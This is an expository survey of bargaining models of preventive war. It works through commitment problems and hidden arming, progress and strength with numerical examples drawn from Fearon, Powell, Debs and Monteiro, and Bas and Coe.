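# Preventive attack and bargaining when a rival's growing power is imperfectly observed

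## How a shift in power can cause war, and what may be hidden about it

Bargaining models of war treat armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, either can fight for it, and both would lose lives and wealth by fighting. Political scientists use these models to work out when leaders who weigh losses and risks sensibly would still go to war. One such case is preventive attack, in which a state accepts losses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Here R, the rising side, is the party whose power is or may be growing, and D, the declining side, is the party that loses relative power if R's power grows. Power means a side's chance of winning an open conflict, and therefore also the terms it can demand without fighting.

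D seldom sees R's growth clearly. R may keep a weapons programme secret, or D may know about the programme but not how advanced it is. A new technology may also turn out stronger or weaker than its makers expected. D may then attack a rival that was no danger, wait too long, or concede more than the rival's strength warrants. An older and more basic question is why a shift in power should lead to war even when everyone can see it coming.

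### Why war needs explaining

Fighting destroys lives and resources, and leaders know this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made why they fight anyway the central puzzle of the field. Whatever division of the stake a war would produce, the two sides could agree on it in advance and save what the fighting would have consumed. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept a leader from getting something at least as good by agreement, not just that the leader expected to gain by fighting.

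Let the stake have size 1. D wins a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the two sides bear costs *c*D and *c*R, measured in the same units as the stake. War is worth *p* − *c*D to D and 1 − *p* − *c*R to R, so both sides prefer to war any peaceful split that gives D more than *p* − *c*D and less than *p* + *c*R. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. If D would win with probability 0.9 and each side's cost is 0.05, the range runs from 0.85 to 0.95. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31.

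The assumptions behind this result are fairly weak. The stake must be divisible, neither side can be risk-seeking, and there must be one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Two states that cannot split a territory could avoid war by drawing lots for it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the territory.

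That leaves two standard explanations. One is private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows things about its forces or its willingness to fight that its opponent does not, so the opponent has to make demands without that information. Suppose a state has an even chance of victory and a war cost of 0.1. It knows only that its opponent's cost lies between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A demand for half the stake would be safe, but by Fearon's formula the state does best to demand 0.65. An opponent with a cost below 0.15 then fights, so the state runs a 37.5 per cent risk of a war it would rather avoid, but the demand is still worth about 0.56 on average, against 0.5 for the safe one.

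The demanding state cannot learn what its opponent is hiding by asking, because every kind of opponent would give the answer that brings the smallest demand. Fearon proved for this game that, so long as the demanding state does not choose at random among demands, announcements that do not affect either side's payoffs change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German state secretary, Jagow, had already written to London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly acts such as mobilisation are more believable than words, but partly because they raise the danger of war.

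Private information of this sort explains why there is a risk of war, but not why a particular war occurred. On these grounds, Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and he compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. The objection is fair, and it also applies to many models of hidden power, from which one can derive at most the probability of an attack.

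The other standard explanation is the commitment problem. A settlement that both sides prefer to conflict can fail because one of them cannot commit to keeping it, and no court or police force can make states keep their agreements. This matters most when power is shifting, because the side that gains power will later have the motive and the means to reopen the bargain.

### A shift that both sides can see

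In a small example, the dispute lasts two periods, with a stake of size 1 in each. Both sides know that D's chance of winning a war is 0.9 in the first period and will fall to *p*′ in the second. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 per period, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the stake in both. D makes the offers, and R either accepts or fights. A payoff in the second period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff in the first. This weight, called the discount factor, represents impatience or the chance that the second period never comes.

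If D attacks at once, it expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 in each period. The two periods together carry a weight of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so war is worth

0.85 × 1.9 = 1.615.

To value peace, start from the end. In the second period R could get (1 − *p*′) − 0.05 by fighting. D has to offer R that much and keeps the rest, *p*′ + 0.05. In the first period D cannot receive more than the whole stake, which is 1. The best peace D can hope for is therefore worth

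1 + 0.9 × (*p*′ + 0.05).

If D's later chance is 0.3, this comes to 1.315, and D attacks. If its later chance is 0.7, peace is worth 1.675, and D lives with the decline. The dividing line is at about 0.63. (R would go along with giving up the entire first-period stake. When *p*′ is 0.3, fighting at once is worth only 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 to R, while a quiet first period brings it 0.65 in the second, or 0.585 after discounting.)

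Both sides would do better than war at *p*′ = 0.3 if R kept a promise to give D 0.86 of the stake in each period. D would get 1.634, which is more than it gets from war, and R would get 0.266, nearly three times its payoff from war. But D has no reason to believe the promise, because in the second period R can secure 0.65 by fighting and would not accept 0.14. The two sides fight because they expect the odds to shift toward R. They agree about the odds in both periods, and neither has misjudged anything.

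Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. D attacks for that reason, not because it expects R to attack later. D has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the terms would not worsen and D would have no need to attack in the first period.

D attacks when the effect of arming, E, is larger than the cost of attack, C. C is the total value that a war destroys for both sides, here 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19. E is the discounted gain in R's bargaining terms once its new power arrives. In this example, E equals the discounted value of what R can secure by fighting in the second period, minus what it can secure by fighting at the outset. E is 0.585 − 0.095 = 0.49 when *p*′ is 0.3 and 0.225 − 0.095 = 0.13 when *p*′ is 0.7, so D attacks only in the first case.

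Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derived this comparison for a much wider class of games. Two parties divide a flow of benefits, and neither can commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the flow. If the amount one party can lock in will rise from one period to the next by more than the use of power would destroy, no peaceful path is stable. The parties need not be states. In one of the models Powell reinterprets, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic slump because a coup destroys less then. The poor majority in power would promise years of low taxes to avoid the coup, but once the economy recovers, the threat of a coup will be gone and the majority will no longer have a reason to keep taxes low.

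How large the shift must be to cause war depends on how the losses from war are modelled. In Fearon's version, the dispute goes on for ever and a war inflicts a fixed, one-time loss on each side. D then attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*D(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are R's chances of victory before and after the shift, *c*D is D's loss from war, and δ is the discount factor. As the sides become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality approaches zero, so even a modest shift is enough. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the stake in every later period, so the loss remains large however patient the sides are. The shift in the probability of victory must then exceed *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of the stake, for example, R's chance of victory must rise by more than 11 percentage points from one period to the next.

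Powell acknowledges that this requirement is demanding. In the 2004 article he recalled his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way. His *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* adds that a declining side can often offset part of the decline by spending more on arms, and it leaves open how much the mechanism matters in practice. The best statistical support he cites comes from American state legislatures, where a few seats can move control from one party to the other. Between countries, the shifts that could plausibly meet the requirement are sudden steps. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) lists several that gave a rival a motive to attack: the completion of Russia's trans-Siberian railway in 1904, Czechoslovakia's arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear program. Such steps are also harder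 to observe from abroad than population or economic growth, so the shifts most likely to meet Powell's requirement are often ones that D sees badly.

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) distinguishes prevention from pre-emption, which are easily confused. A pre-emptive attacker thinks an attack on it is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventive attacker may face no such threat for years, but it prefers war now to fighting or accepting worse terms later. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the bargaining model, peace breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs. If each side's costs are 0.05, that means by more than 0.1. Powell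 showed that pre-emption and prevention follow a related logic. A side that waits gives its opponent the first-strike advantage, and when that advantage is big, waiting amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. In practice, though, a preventive attacker needs evidence about what its rival will become, rather than about what its rival is about to do.

Scholars disagree about how often preventive motives start wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and treats it as one cause among several. Fearon's own reading of 1914 is closer to Levy's view. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been hard to rely on once Russia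 was stronger. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war, and uncertainty about how Russia would respond helped bring it about.

### What D may be unable to see

In 1995 Fearon left the combination of preventive motives and private information as a topic for future research. The combination is awkward because, when there is an underlying commitment problem, learning the truth about a rival may either remove a reason for war or create one. In the usual models of private information, war would disappear if the sides knew everything about each other, since each would then find the concession that satisfies its opponent. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain made repeated concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted, and grew readier to fight as it became more certain. Days before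 the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

In the two-period example, the outcome depended on whether *p*′ was above or below 0.63, and D knew the value of *p*′. D might lack this knowledge in four distinct ways.

Under *hidden arming*, D cannot see whether R has chosen to invest in new power. For example, American leaders cited fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary reason for invading Iraq in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have modelled hidden arming, which is distinctive because R considers what D will notice when deciding whether to arm.

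In cases of *hidden progress*, D knows or assumes that R is investing but cannot tell how near it is to success. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model this case. When officials in Washington debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994, they knew the facilities existed but had to estimate how close North Korea was to a usable weapon. D's problem is largely timing, since an attack may come too early to be needed or too late to work.

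With *hidden strength*, R knows how strong it is now and D does not. Japan had spent a decade reforming and training its army before it went to war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began at once, while Russian leaders thought defeat was almost impossible and refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not usefully correct them, because Russia would have discounted a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A country can occupy both roles at once, as Japan did. Russia underrated its existing strength, but Japan was also a declining side that feared the railway and a larger Russian fleet would weaken its position.

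The remaining possibility is *shared uncertainty*, in which neither side knows how far power will shift. German generals before 1914 feared that by 1917, when Russia's army reforms and railway modernisation would be complete, they might be unable to win a war on two fronts. Russian planners knew more about the reforms than Berlin did, but presumably they could not confidently predict how much the reforms would help in battle. D must then decide based on the average outcome. Suppose that in the two-period example *p*′ will turn out to be 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and that neither side learns which until the second period. Peace is worth 1.495 to D on average, less than the 1.615 it can get from war, so D attacks. Half the time, it will have attacked a rival whose growth it could have accepted. This is a mistaken attack, meaning one that is rational on the evidence but aimed at a rival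 that was not arming or was not going to be as strong as feared.

These situations call for different remedies. When R knows something D does not, it can in principle open its factories to prove that it is not arming, or show how far a program has progressed, provided D believes what it is shown. Under shared uncertainty, R has no private information to reveal, so its candour does not reduce D's uncertainty.

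All four concern present or future power, which distinguishes them from uncertainty about resolve. Resolve is a side's willingness to fight over a given stake, which depends on how much it values the stake relative to the costs. German leaders in 1914 could count British divisions well enough but did not know whether Britain would send them. The 37.5 per cent risk of war worked out above came only from uncertainty about resolve, since both sides fully agreed on the odds of victory.

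Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. In the $100 example, if both players feel sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Hidden strength can produce this disagreement, as it did in 1904, but hidden arming and hidden progress need not, because D and R may still agree about who would win today. Fearon adds, following the economist John Harsanyi, that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimates, so mutual optimism between rational sides has to come from private information. Even then, a rational leader who sees an opponent stand firm ought to conclude that the opponent may be stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no clear instance of leaders reasoning this way during a crisis, though they regularly revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He takes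 this as a hint that mutual optimism may owe more to limits on human reasoning than to military secrets.

Models of hidden power need some tools that the visible-shift example did not, including Bayes's rule, which states how a belief should change with evidence. Suppose D thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that R is arming, and D's intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases when R is arming and in 10 per cent when it is not. After an alarm, the chance that R is arming is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half, even though the service is right nine times in ten.

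In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side does the best it can at every point in the game, given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. D's opening belief of one in ten would then have to match how often R arms in that equilibrium, rather than simply being assumed.

Some of these games have no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably. R would arm if it were certain that D would not attack, but D would attack if it were certain that R would arm. R would then do better not to arm, but if D knew R was not arming, it would have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, the two sides instead use mixed strategies, choosing among their actions with fixed probabilities. R arms and D attacks, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its options.

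## When the declining side cannot see whether its rival is arming

In the two-period example, R grew stronger whatever anyone did. But many of the shifts that frighten governments happen only because a state chooses to arm, for example by building an enrichment plant or buying missiles. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, hold that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments rather than from economic growth. If they are right, D can threaten to attack if R arms, which may deter R from arming. D has no such option against a growing economy. But the threat works only if D notices that R is arming, and R may hope to arm undetected.

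### The order of moves

The game lasts two periods, with a stake of size 1 to divide in each.

1. R decides in secret whether to pay a cost *k* to arm. New arms take one period to arrive.
2. If R has armed, D finds out with probability *s*. If R has not armed, D never receives evidence that it has. Evidence of arming is therefore always correct, while a lack of evidence can mean either that R is innocent or that D's intelligence service missed something.
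3. D attacks, or it offers R a share of the first-period stake. R accepts the offer or fights.
4. In the second period D makes another offer. R bargains from its new strength if it armed and D left it alone, and from its old strength otherwise.

In the earlier example, the winner of a war kept the stake permanently. Here, an attack only destroys the new arms, and the two sides then continue bargaining at the old balance of power. C is the value that one period of fighting destroys, which equals 1 minus the two sides' combined payoff from war. E is the discount factor times the amount by which the new arms raise R's payoff from fighting. If the arms raise that payoff by a third of the stake and the discount factor is 0.9, E is 0.30.

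D never offers R more than R could get by fighting. R's first-period payoff is therefore the same whether D attacks or makes an offer, and an attack hurts R only by wasting its investment in arms. D keeps everything that peace saves. If R is unarmed, D does better by C when it holds back than when it attacks. If R has armed, holding back still saves C, but D then loses E in the second period. So D wants to attack when

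(probability that R has armed) × E > C.

The running example uses E = 0.30, C = 0.10 and *k* = 0.05, so D attacks once it is more than one-third sure that R has armed.

### Peace when arming is visible

Suppose first that D always notices when R arms, so that *s* = 1. If E is greater than C, D attacks any R that arms. R would lose both *k* and the arms, and would bargain in the second period from the same position as before. R therefore does not arm, and D has no reason to attack. If E is smaller than C, D would rather accept an armed rival than fight. R then arms if E is greater than *k*, and power shifts without a war, with D conceding more in the second period.

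An E greater than C led to war when R's growth was beyond anyone's control, but it prevents war when R chooses whether to arm and D can observe that choice. The inequality makes D's threat to attack credible, so R would not benefit from arming. R therefore does not need to make a promise that D would doubt.

Debs and Monteiro prove that war does not occur at any detection rate, even zero, if E is less than *k* or less than C. R has no reason to arm if E is below *k*, and D has no reason to stop R from arming if E is below C.

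War therefore requires E to exceed both costs and D's intelligence to be poor enough. Suppose D attacks only when it has evidence. If R arms, it escapes detection with probability 1 − *s*, so arming gains it (1 − *s*)E on average and costs *k*. If (1 − *s*)E is no larger than *k*, R still does not arm. In the running example, this holds once *s* reaches 5/6, so peace lasts even if D would miss one armed rival in six, because a one-in-six chance of gaining 0.30 is worth 0.05, the cost of arming.

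### When R can hope to escape notice

Below that detection rate, both sides must use mixed strategies. R arms with probability *q*. D attacks whenever it has evidence of arming, and otherwise holds back with probability *r*.

R is willing to randomize only if arming and not arming are worth the same to it. An R that arms benefits if D misses the arming and then holds back, so

(1 − *s*) × *r* × E = *k*, which gives *r* = *k* / [(1 − *s*)E].

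D is willing to randomize only if, having found nothing, it is exactly sure enough of R's guilt to be indifferent about attacking. R arms and escapes detection with probability *q*(1 − *s*), and D finds nothing with probability 1 − *qs*. By Bayes's rule, the chance that R has armed when D has found nothing is the ratio of the two, so

[*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)] × E = C, which gives *q* = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)E/C].

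Peace lasts only if D finds no evidence of arming and then holds back, so the probability of attack is 1 − (1 − *qs*)*r*. A mistaken attack happens when R has not armed and D attacks without evidence, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). Dividing this by the probability of attack gives the share of attacks that are mistaken.

When *s* is 0.5, *q* is one half and *r* is one third. Out of 300 such rivalries, R arms in 150, and D detects 75 of these and attacks. D finds nothing in the other 225. R has armed in 75 of those and not in 150, so the chance that it has armed is one third, which makes D indifferent between attacking and holding back. D attacks in two thirds of these cases, hitting 50 armed rivals and 100 unarmed ones. In total, D attacks 225 times, or in 75 per cent of rivalries, and 100 of those attacks, or 44 per cent, are mistaken. In the remaining 25 cases where R arms, it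 is not attacked.

D's intelligence service raises no false alarms in these 300 cases. All 100 mistaken attacks come after the service correctly finds no arming. D attacks because it knows that the service misses arming half the time it occurs, and that R knows this too.

Other detection rates give the following results, with E, C and *k* unchanged.

| Detection rate *s* | R arms | D holds back when it finds nothing | Chance of attack | Mistaken share of attacks |
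|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 83% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 83% | 64% | 7% |
| just below 5/6 | 75% | nearly 100% | 63% | nearly 0% |
| 5/6 or higher | 0% | 100% | 0% | no attacks |

Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, as detection improves, war becomes possible under fewer conditions and less likely where it is still possible, and fewer attacks are mistaken. In the table, going from no intelligence to a detection rate just short of 5/6 lowers the chance of attack by only about 20 percentage points, and the last small improvement removes the remaining 63.

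### Better intelligence and more arming

The column for R's arming shows that, contrary to what one might expect, R arms more often as detection improves, up to the threshold. This follows from Debs and Monteiro's own formula for *q*, whose denominator, *s* + (1 − *s*)E/C, shrinks as *s* grows because E is larger than C wherever war is possible. Debs and Monteiro present visibility as a restraint on arming, since full transparency deters R and the chance of escaping notice tempts it. That is correct as a comparison between the two ends of the scale, but their formal results on better information cover the conditions for war, its probability and the mistaken share, and not how often R arms.

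This happens because a clean report from a good intelligence service reassures D. If R armed no more often than before, D would hold back every time it found nothing, and R would then have every reason to arm. R's arming therefore has to rise until a clean report again leaves D in doubt. A government that improved its detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would see its rivals arm in 71 per cent of cases instead of 50, and might well conclude that the spending had done harm, even though its mistaken attacks would have fallen from 33 to 5 in every 100 rivalries.

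The indifference conditions also determine each side's expected payoff. When D finds nothing, it does equally well by holding back and by attacking, and when it finds evidence it attacks, so its expected payoff is always what it would get by attacking outright. R's is always what it would get by never arming. Neither payoff depends on *s*. Compared with a peace in which R does not arm, the two sides together lose exactly C, or 0.10, at every detection rate below the threshold. At *s* = 0.5 this loss comes from a 75 per cent chance of a war that destroys 0.10 and a 50 per cent chance that R spends 0.05 on arms. At *s* = 0.8 war accounts for about 0.064 of it and arms for 0.036. As detection improves, less of the loss comes from war and more from arms, until both losses disappear at the threshold. On these assumptions D should pay up to 0.10 for espionage that raises *s* above 5/6, and nothing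 for espionage that leaves it at 0.8.

R does not profit from this either, because its gains when it arms and D does not attack only just cover its spending on arms when D attacks. Announcing that it will not arm would not help R, since it could say the same thing while arming, and D would therefore have no reason to believe it.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro concludes that commitment problems cause fewer wars than scholars had thought and imperfect information causes more. The claim about commitment problems needs qualifying, because D minds R's new arms only if R would use them to reopen the bargain. If R could bind itself to the old terms, E would be zero and D could ignore R's arming. Hidden arming causes war only when R cannot make that promise and D cannot watch R closely, so solving either problem would be enough to prevent it.

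### How long an attack disarms the target

Bombing a reactor may set a programme back two years or end it. To study the difference, Debs and Monteiro extend the game to infinitely many periods. Each period repeats the first as long as R remains unarmed. If R arms and D does not stop it, R keeps its new power permanently. If D attacks, R cannot arm for the next *N* periods but can do so again afterwards.

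E now stands for the discounted value of a permanent gain in R's terms. D has to weigh it against more than one war, because R may try again. An attack in every period in which R regains the chance to arm would cost, in total,

C / (1 − δ^(*N*+1)),

where δ is the discount factor. War is possible only if E is greater than this sum. Keep C at 0.10 and E at 0.30, with δ at 0.9. If an attack buys two periods, the repeated wars cost 0.37, and D prefers to let R arm. If it buys three, they cost 0.29, and D becomes willing to fight.

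The formula for *r* is the same as before, so at *s* = 0.5 D still holds back one time in three when it finds nothing. The formula for *q* becomes

*q* = 1 / [1 + (1 − *s*)/(1 − δ) × (E/C\* − 1)],

where C\* is the total cost of the repeated wars. The percentages below apply to any one period in which R is free to arm.

| An attack disarms R for | R arms | Chance of attack | Mistaken share of attacks |
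|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods or fewer | 100% | 0% | no attacks |
| 3 periods | 86% | 81% | 11% |
| 5 periods | 33% | 72% | 62% |
| 10 periods | 16% | 69% | 81% |
| ever after | 9% | 68% | 89% |

Debs and Monteiro show that this pattern is general. The longer an attack disarms the target, the wider the range of conditions under which D may attack. Within that range attacks become less likely, and more of them are mistaken. (The table leaves out concessions that D might pay R not to arm. In this example they could keep the peace unless an attack disarmed R for 18 periods or more.)

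D gains more from an attack whose effects last longer, so it needs less suspicion to launch one, and R must arm less often to keep D undecided. D still holds back one time in three, because that rate depends on what arming is worth to R. When *N* rises from three periods to ten, R arms less than a fifth as often, but the risk of attack falls only from 81 to 69 per cent, so R is still likely to be attacked even though it almost never arms. This matters for weapons policy because bombs that reach deeper bunkers, or invasions that replace a government outright, raise *N*. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Debs and Monteiro use as their illustration, was an attack of the lasting kind.

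### Growth that R would choose anyway

The theory's prediction of peace depends on arming being a choice that a threat can reverse. A country whose population and industry are growing cannot easily stop that growth, and would not want to. The earlier model applies to such a rival, and in that model D's seeing the shift in power clearly does nothing to prevent a war over it.

Many investments have both military and civilian uses. Reactors produce electricity and rockets launch satellites, so R may want them even if they do nothing for its bargaining position. In the model, this civilian benefit lowers *k*, the net cost of arming. If the benefit is larger than the expense, and R keeps it even when D attacks, then *k* is negative. R then invests whatever D threatens, and if E is greater than C, there is a war even though D sees the investment. Debs and Monteiro think it plausible that arming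 costs less than a preventive war, but that still assumes *k* is positive, which may not be true for dual-use technology.

The assumption that D takes the whole gain from avoiding war may also make peace look harder to keep than it is. Under that assumption, R loses only its wasted investment when D attacks. If the two sides instead split the gain, 0.05 each, an R that D catches arming loses its share as well as its arms. The detection rate needed to keep the peace then drops from 0.83 to 0.71. It would drop further for a leader who expects to lose office or life in an attack.

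### False alarms

Real intelligence services can also report weapons that do not exist. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a closely related game in which the service reports the truth with a probability between one half and one, whether or not R is building a bomb.

Suppose that D's service in the running example also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of cases where R has not armed. At a detection rate of 0.5, these false alarms have little effect. They raise the chance of attack from 75 to 76 per cent and the share of attacks that are mistaken from 44 to 48 per cent.

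At a detection rate of 0.9, false alarms have a far greater effect. Without them, R would not arm and there would be no war. With them, if R never armed, D would know that every alarm was false and would ignore it, so R could then arm safely. R must therefore arm just often enough that D is indifferent between attacking and not attacking after an alarm. D is indifferent when one alarm in three is real, which happens if R arms in about 5 per cent of cases. For R to be indifferent between arming and not arming, D must attack after 93 per cent of alarms. D then attacks in 13 per cent of all cases, and two thirds of those attacks are mistaken.

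Even with perfect detection, the mistaken share stays at two thirds as long as some alarms are false, because D acts on an alarm only if the chance of guilt is at least C/E. The complete peace at high detection rates is therefore fragile, since it requires evidence that could not have come from an innocent rival, such as a photograph of a warhead. Evidence that the rival bought aluminium tubes would not be enough, because an innocent state might have bought them too.

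The findings of Jelnov and his colleagues conflict with a rising *q*. In their game, worse intelligence never makes R less likely to build a bomb, and over a considerable range it makes R more likely to. Worse intelligence also makes D keener to attack. Their game differs from Debs and Monteiro's in its treatment of false alarms, and in other ways too. R can open its facilities to prove its innocence, though some types of R would rather be attacked than do so, and R's worst outcome is to build a bomb and lose it in an attack. The perverse link between better detection and more arming therefore depends on particular assumptions, and it would be rash to base policy on it.

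The two models do agree that a state can attack a rival even when the evidence indicates that the rival is not arming. Jelnov and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which D attacks after R refuses to open its facilities, even though R has not built a bomb and D's intelligence service has correctly reported this.

### Do states keep each other guessing?

In many models of war, one side has private information from the start because only it knows its own strength. In the Debs and Monteiro game, private information arises only when R makes a decision that D cannot see.

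Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, had shown that this happens in a large class of models. Two states that initially know everything about each other invest in military capacity and then bargain in a crisis. If the talks fail, their strength in war depends on what they invested. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about its investment, although this uncertainty creates a risk of war. The logic resembles the derivation of *q*. If D were certain that R had armed heavily, it would offer generous terms, and R could get those terms without the expense of arming. If D were certain that R had not armed, it would offer little, and R would gain by arming.

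Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. In their models the weapons are ready when the crisis begins, so war comes from a demand that is too high for the rival's actual strength rather than from an attempt to forestall a future shift in power. Because hidden arming also leaves R's strength hidden, one secret decision can expose R to a preventive attack while the weapons are on order and to a misjudged demand after they arrive. Revealing R's present strength would therefore not resolve the uncertainty for long, because R would have the same incentive to become unpredictable again.

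Randomized arming also arises without secrecy, in models where two states choose their arms at the same time and each sees the other's arms before deciding whether to fight. In those models, the two sides' military choices can offset each other and so make peace more likely, but arms spending can also rise, so the effect on welfare is unclear.

All these results rest on mixed strategies, but governments do not decide on war at random. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) exclude from their model any equilibrium in which D keeps randomizing over an attack however long it has waited for news, calling such equilibria "empirically implausible". They argue partly that whenever such an equilibrium exists, there is another, better overall, in which D stops attacking. That argument does not apply to Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, where the mixed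 equilibrium is the only one. But Debs and Monteiro share some of these doubts, and in their longer game they set aside the possibility that D might randomize after clear evidence of arming because they consider it "not compelling".

Game theorists' standard reply, which Harsanyi worked out in the 1970s, is that what looks like randomness may be small private differences. Suppose R's leaders know exactly what arming would cost them, while D knows only that it is between 0.045 and 0.055. D's leaders know exactly how costly a war would be, while R knows only that C is between 0.09 and 0.11. All values in each range are equally likely. At *s* = 0.5, neither side now needs to randomize. R arms if its cost is below about 0.05, and D, finding nothing, attacks if C is below about 0.103. An outsider would see R arm 51 per cent of the time and D hold back 33 per cent of the time, almost exactly as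 in the mixed equilibrium.

This answers the complaint about dice, but it does less to resolve another difficulty, that each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. Doubling the price of arms, *k*, from 0.05 to 0.10 at *s* = 0.5 leaves R arming as often as before, but D attacks 50 per cent of the time instead of 75. Doubling C to 0.20 makes war more destructive and also more frequent, with R arming and D attacking 80 per cent of the time each. On this account, export controls on weapons parts would make the country that fears the weapons less likely to attack, without making its rival less likely to arm. For any of this to happen, leaders would have to know each other's costs well and adjust to them finely.

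In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, most of the uncertainty is about the state of R's laboratories, which even R's leaders cannot fully control. Luck decides when R's scientists succeed and when D's spies find out. D's behaviour is largely predictable given what it has learned, although at one point in its wait it may still randomize, attacking with a probability between 0 and 1.

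## When the declining side cannot see how far a rival's programme has got

Under hidden progress, D knows that R has a weapons programme and must decide whether and when to attack it. Bas and Coe built their model around that decision. An earlier version, with more on negotiated deals, is a chapter they co-wrote for Coe's doctoral dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012).

### A programme with two stages

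R must clear two technical hurdles to get the weapon, such as enriching enough uranium and then building a device that works. At the start of each period, D's intelligence reveals R's current stage with probability σ and otherwise reveals nothing. D then attacks or makes an offer. If there is peace, R decides whether to work on the weapon.

In each period of work, R passes the first stage with probability ε. After that, it passes the second with probability λ per period. It can also pass both in one period, with probability ελ. Everyone learns immediately when R passes the second stage, for example because R tests the weapon, and D's chance of winning a war then falls from *p* to *p*′. War ends the game. The winner keeps the stake for ever, and each side bears its cost of war in every period from then on.

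In this model, R always works on the weapon unless the two sides have a deal. The programme costs nothing, D does not reward restraint, and an attack would leave R with its payoff from fighting, which it could have had anyway. In Debs and Monteiro's game, R stood to lose what it had spent on arms, which could deter it from investing. Coe reports that the main results hold when the programme is costly, although war becomes more likely where there is no deal. Since D knows that R is always at work, it learns nothing from news that R is investing and needs to know how far the programme has got.

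### Why D tolerates an early programme

Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *p*′ is 0.5, that war costs each side 0.05 per period, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. A finished weapon raises R's payoff from fighting by 0.4 per period for ever, so E is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 3.6. War destroys 0.1 per period for ever, so C is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.

If D knows that R is in the second stage, it can still put off the attack by a period. R will accept nothing at all for that period, because it hopes to have a weapon soon, so D takes the whole stake instead of its war payoff of 0.85. Against this gain of 0.15, D has to set the risk that R succeeds. D would then lose E, although it would also avoid the later costs of war. D therefore attacks if

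λ × (E − δC) > 1 − *p* + *c*D,

which in this example means 2.7 × λ > 0.15. The dividing line is a 5.6 per cent chance of success per period. If λ is 0.1, D attacks as soon as it finds R in the second stage.

If R is known to be in the first stage, it can get the weapon immediately only by passing both stages in one period. With ε at 0.3, the chance of that is 3 per cent, so D waits. If D would not attack even a programme it knew to be in the second stage, it would not attack earlier either, and R would eventually get the weapon without a war.

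### What D can infer from silence

D may hear nothing about R's programme for several periods. Suppose 1,000 programmes all start in the first stage, with ε at 0.3 and λ at 0.1. After one period, 700 are still in the first stage, 270 have reached the second, and 30 have produced a weapon. D would know about those 30. If it has heard nothing, R's programme must be one of the other 970, and the chance that it has reached the second stage is 270/970, or 28 per cent. After another period without news, 490 are in the first stage and 432 in the second, so the chance rises to 47 per cent.

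In general, the chance that R is still in the first stage after *i* periods is (1 − ε)^*i*. R is in the second stage if it passed the first at some point and has failed at the second ever since. The total chance of this is

*S* = the sum, for *j* from 1 to *i*, of (1 − ε)^(*i*−*j*) × ε × (1 − λ)^*j*,

where *j* is the number of failed attempts at the second stage. D's estimate is *S* / [(1 − ε)^*i* + *S*].

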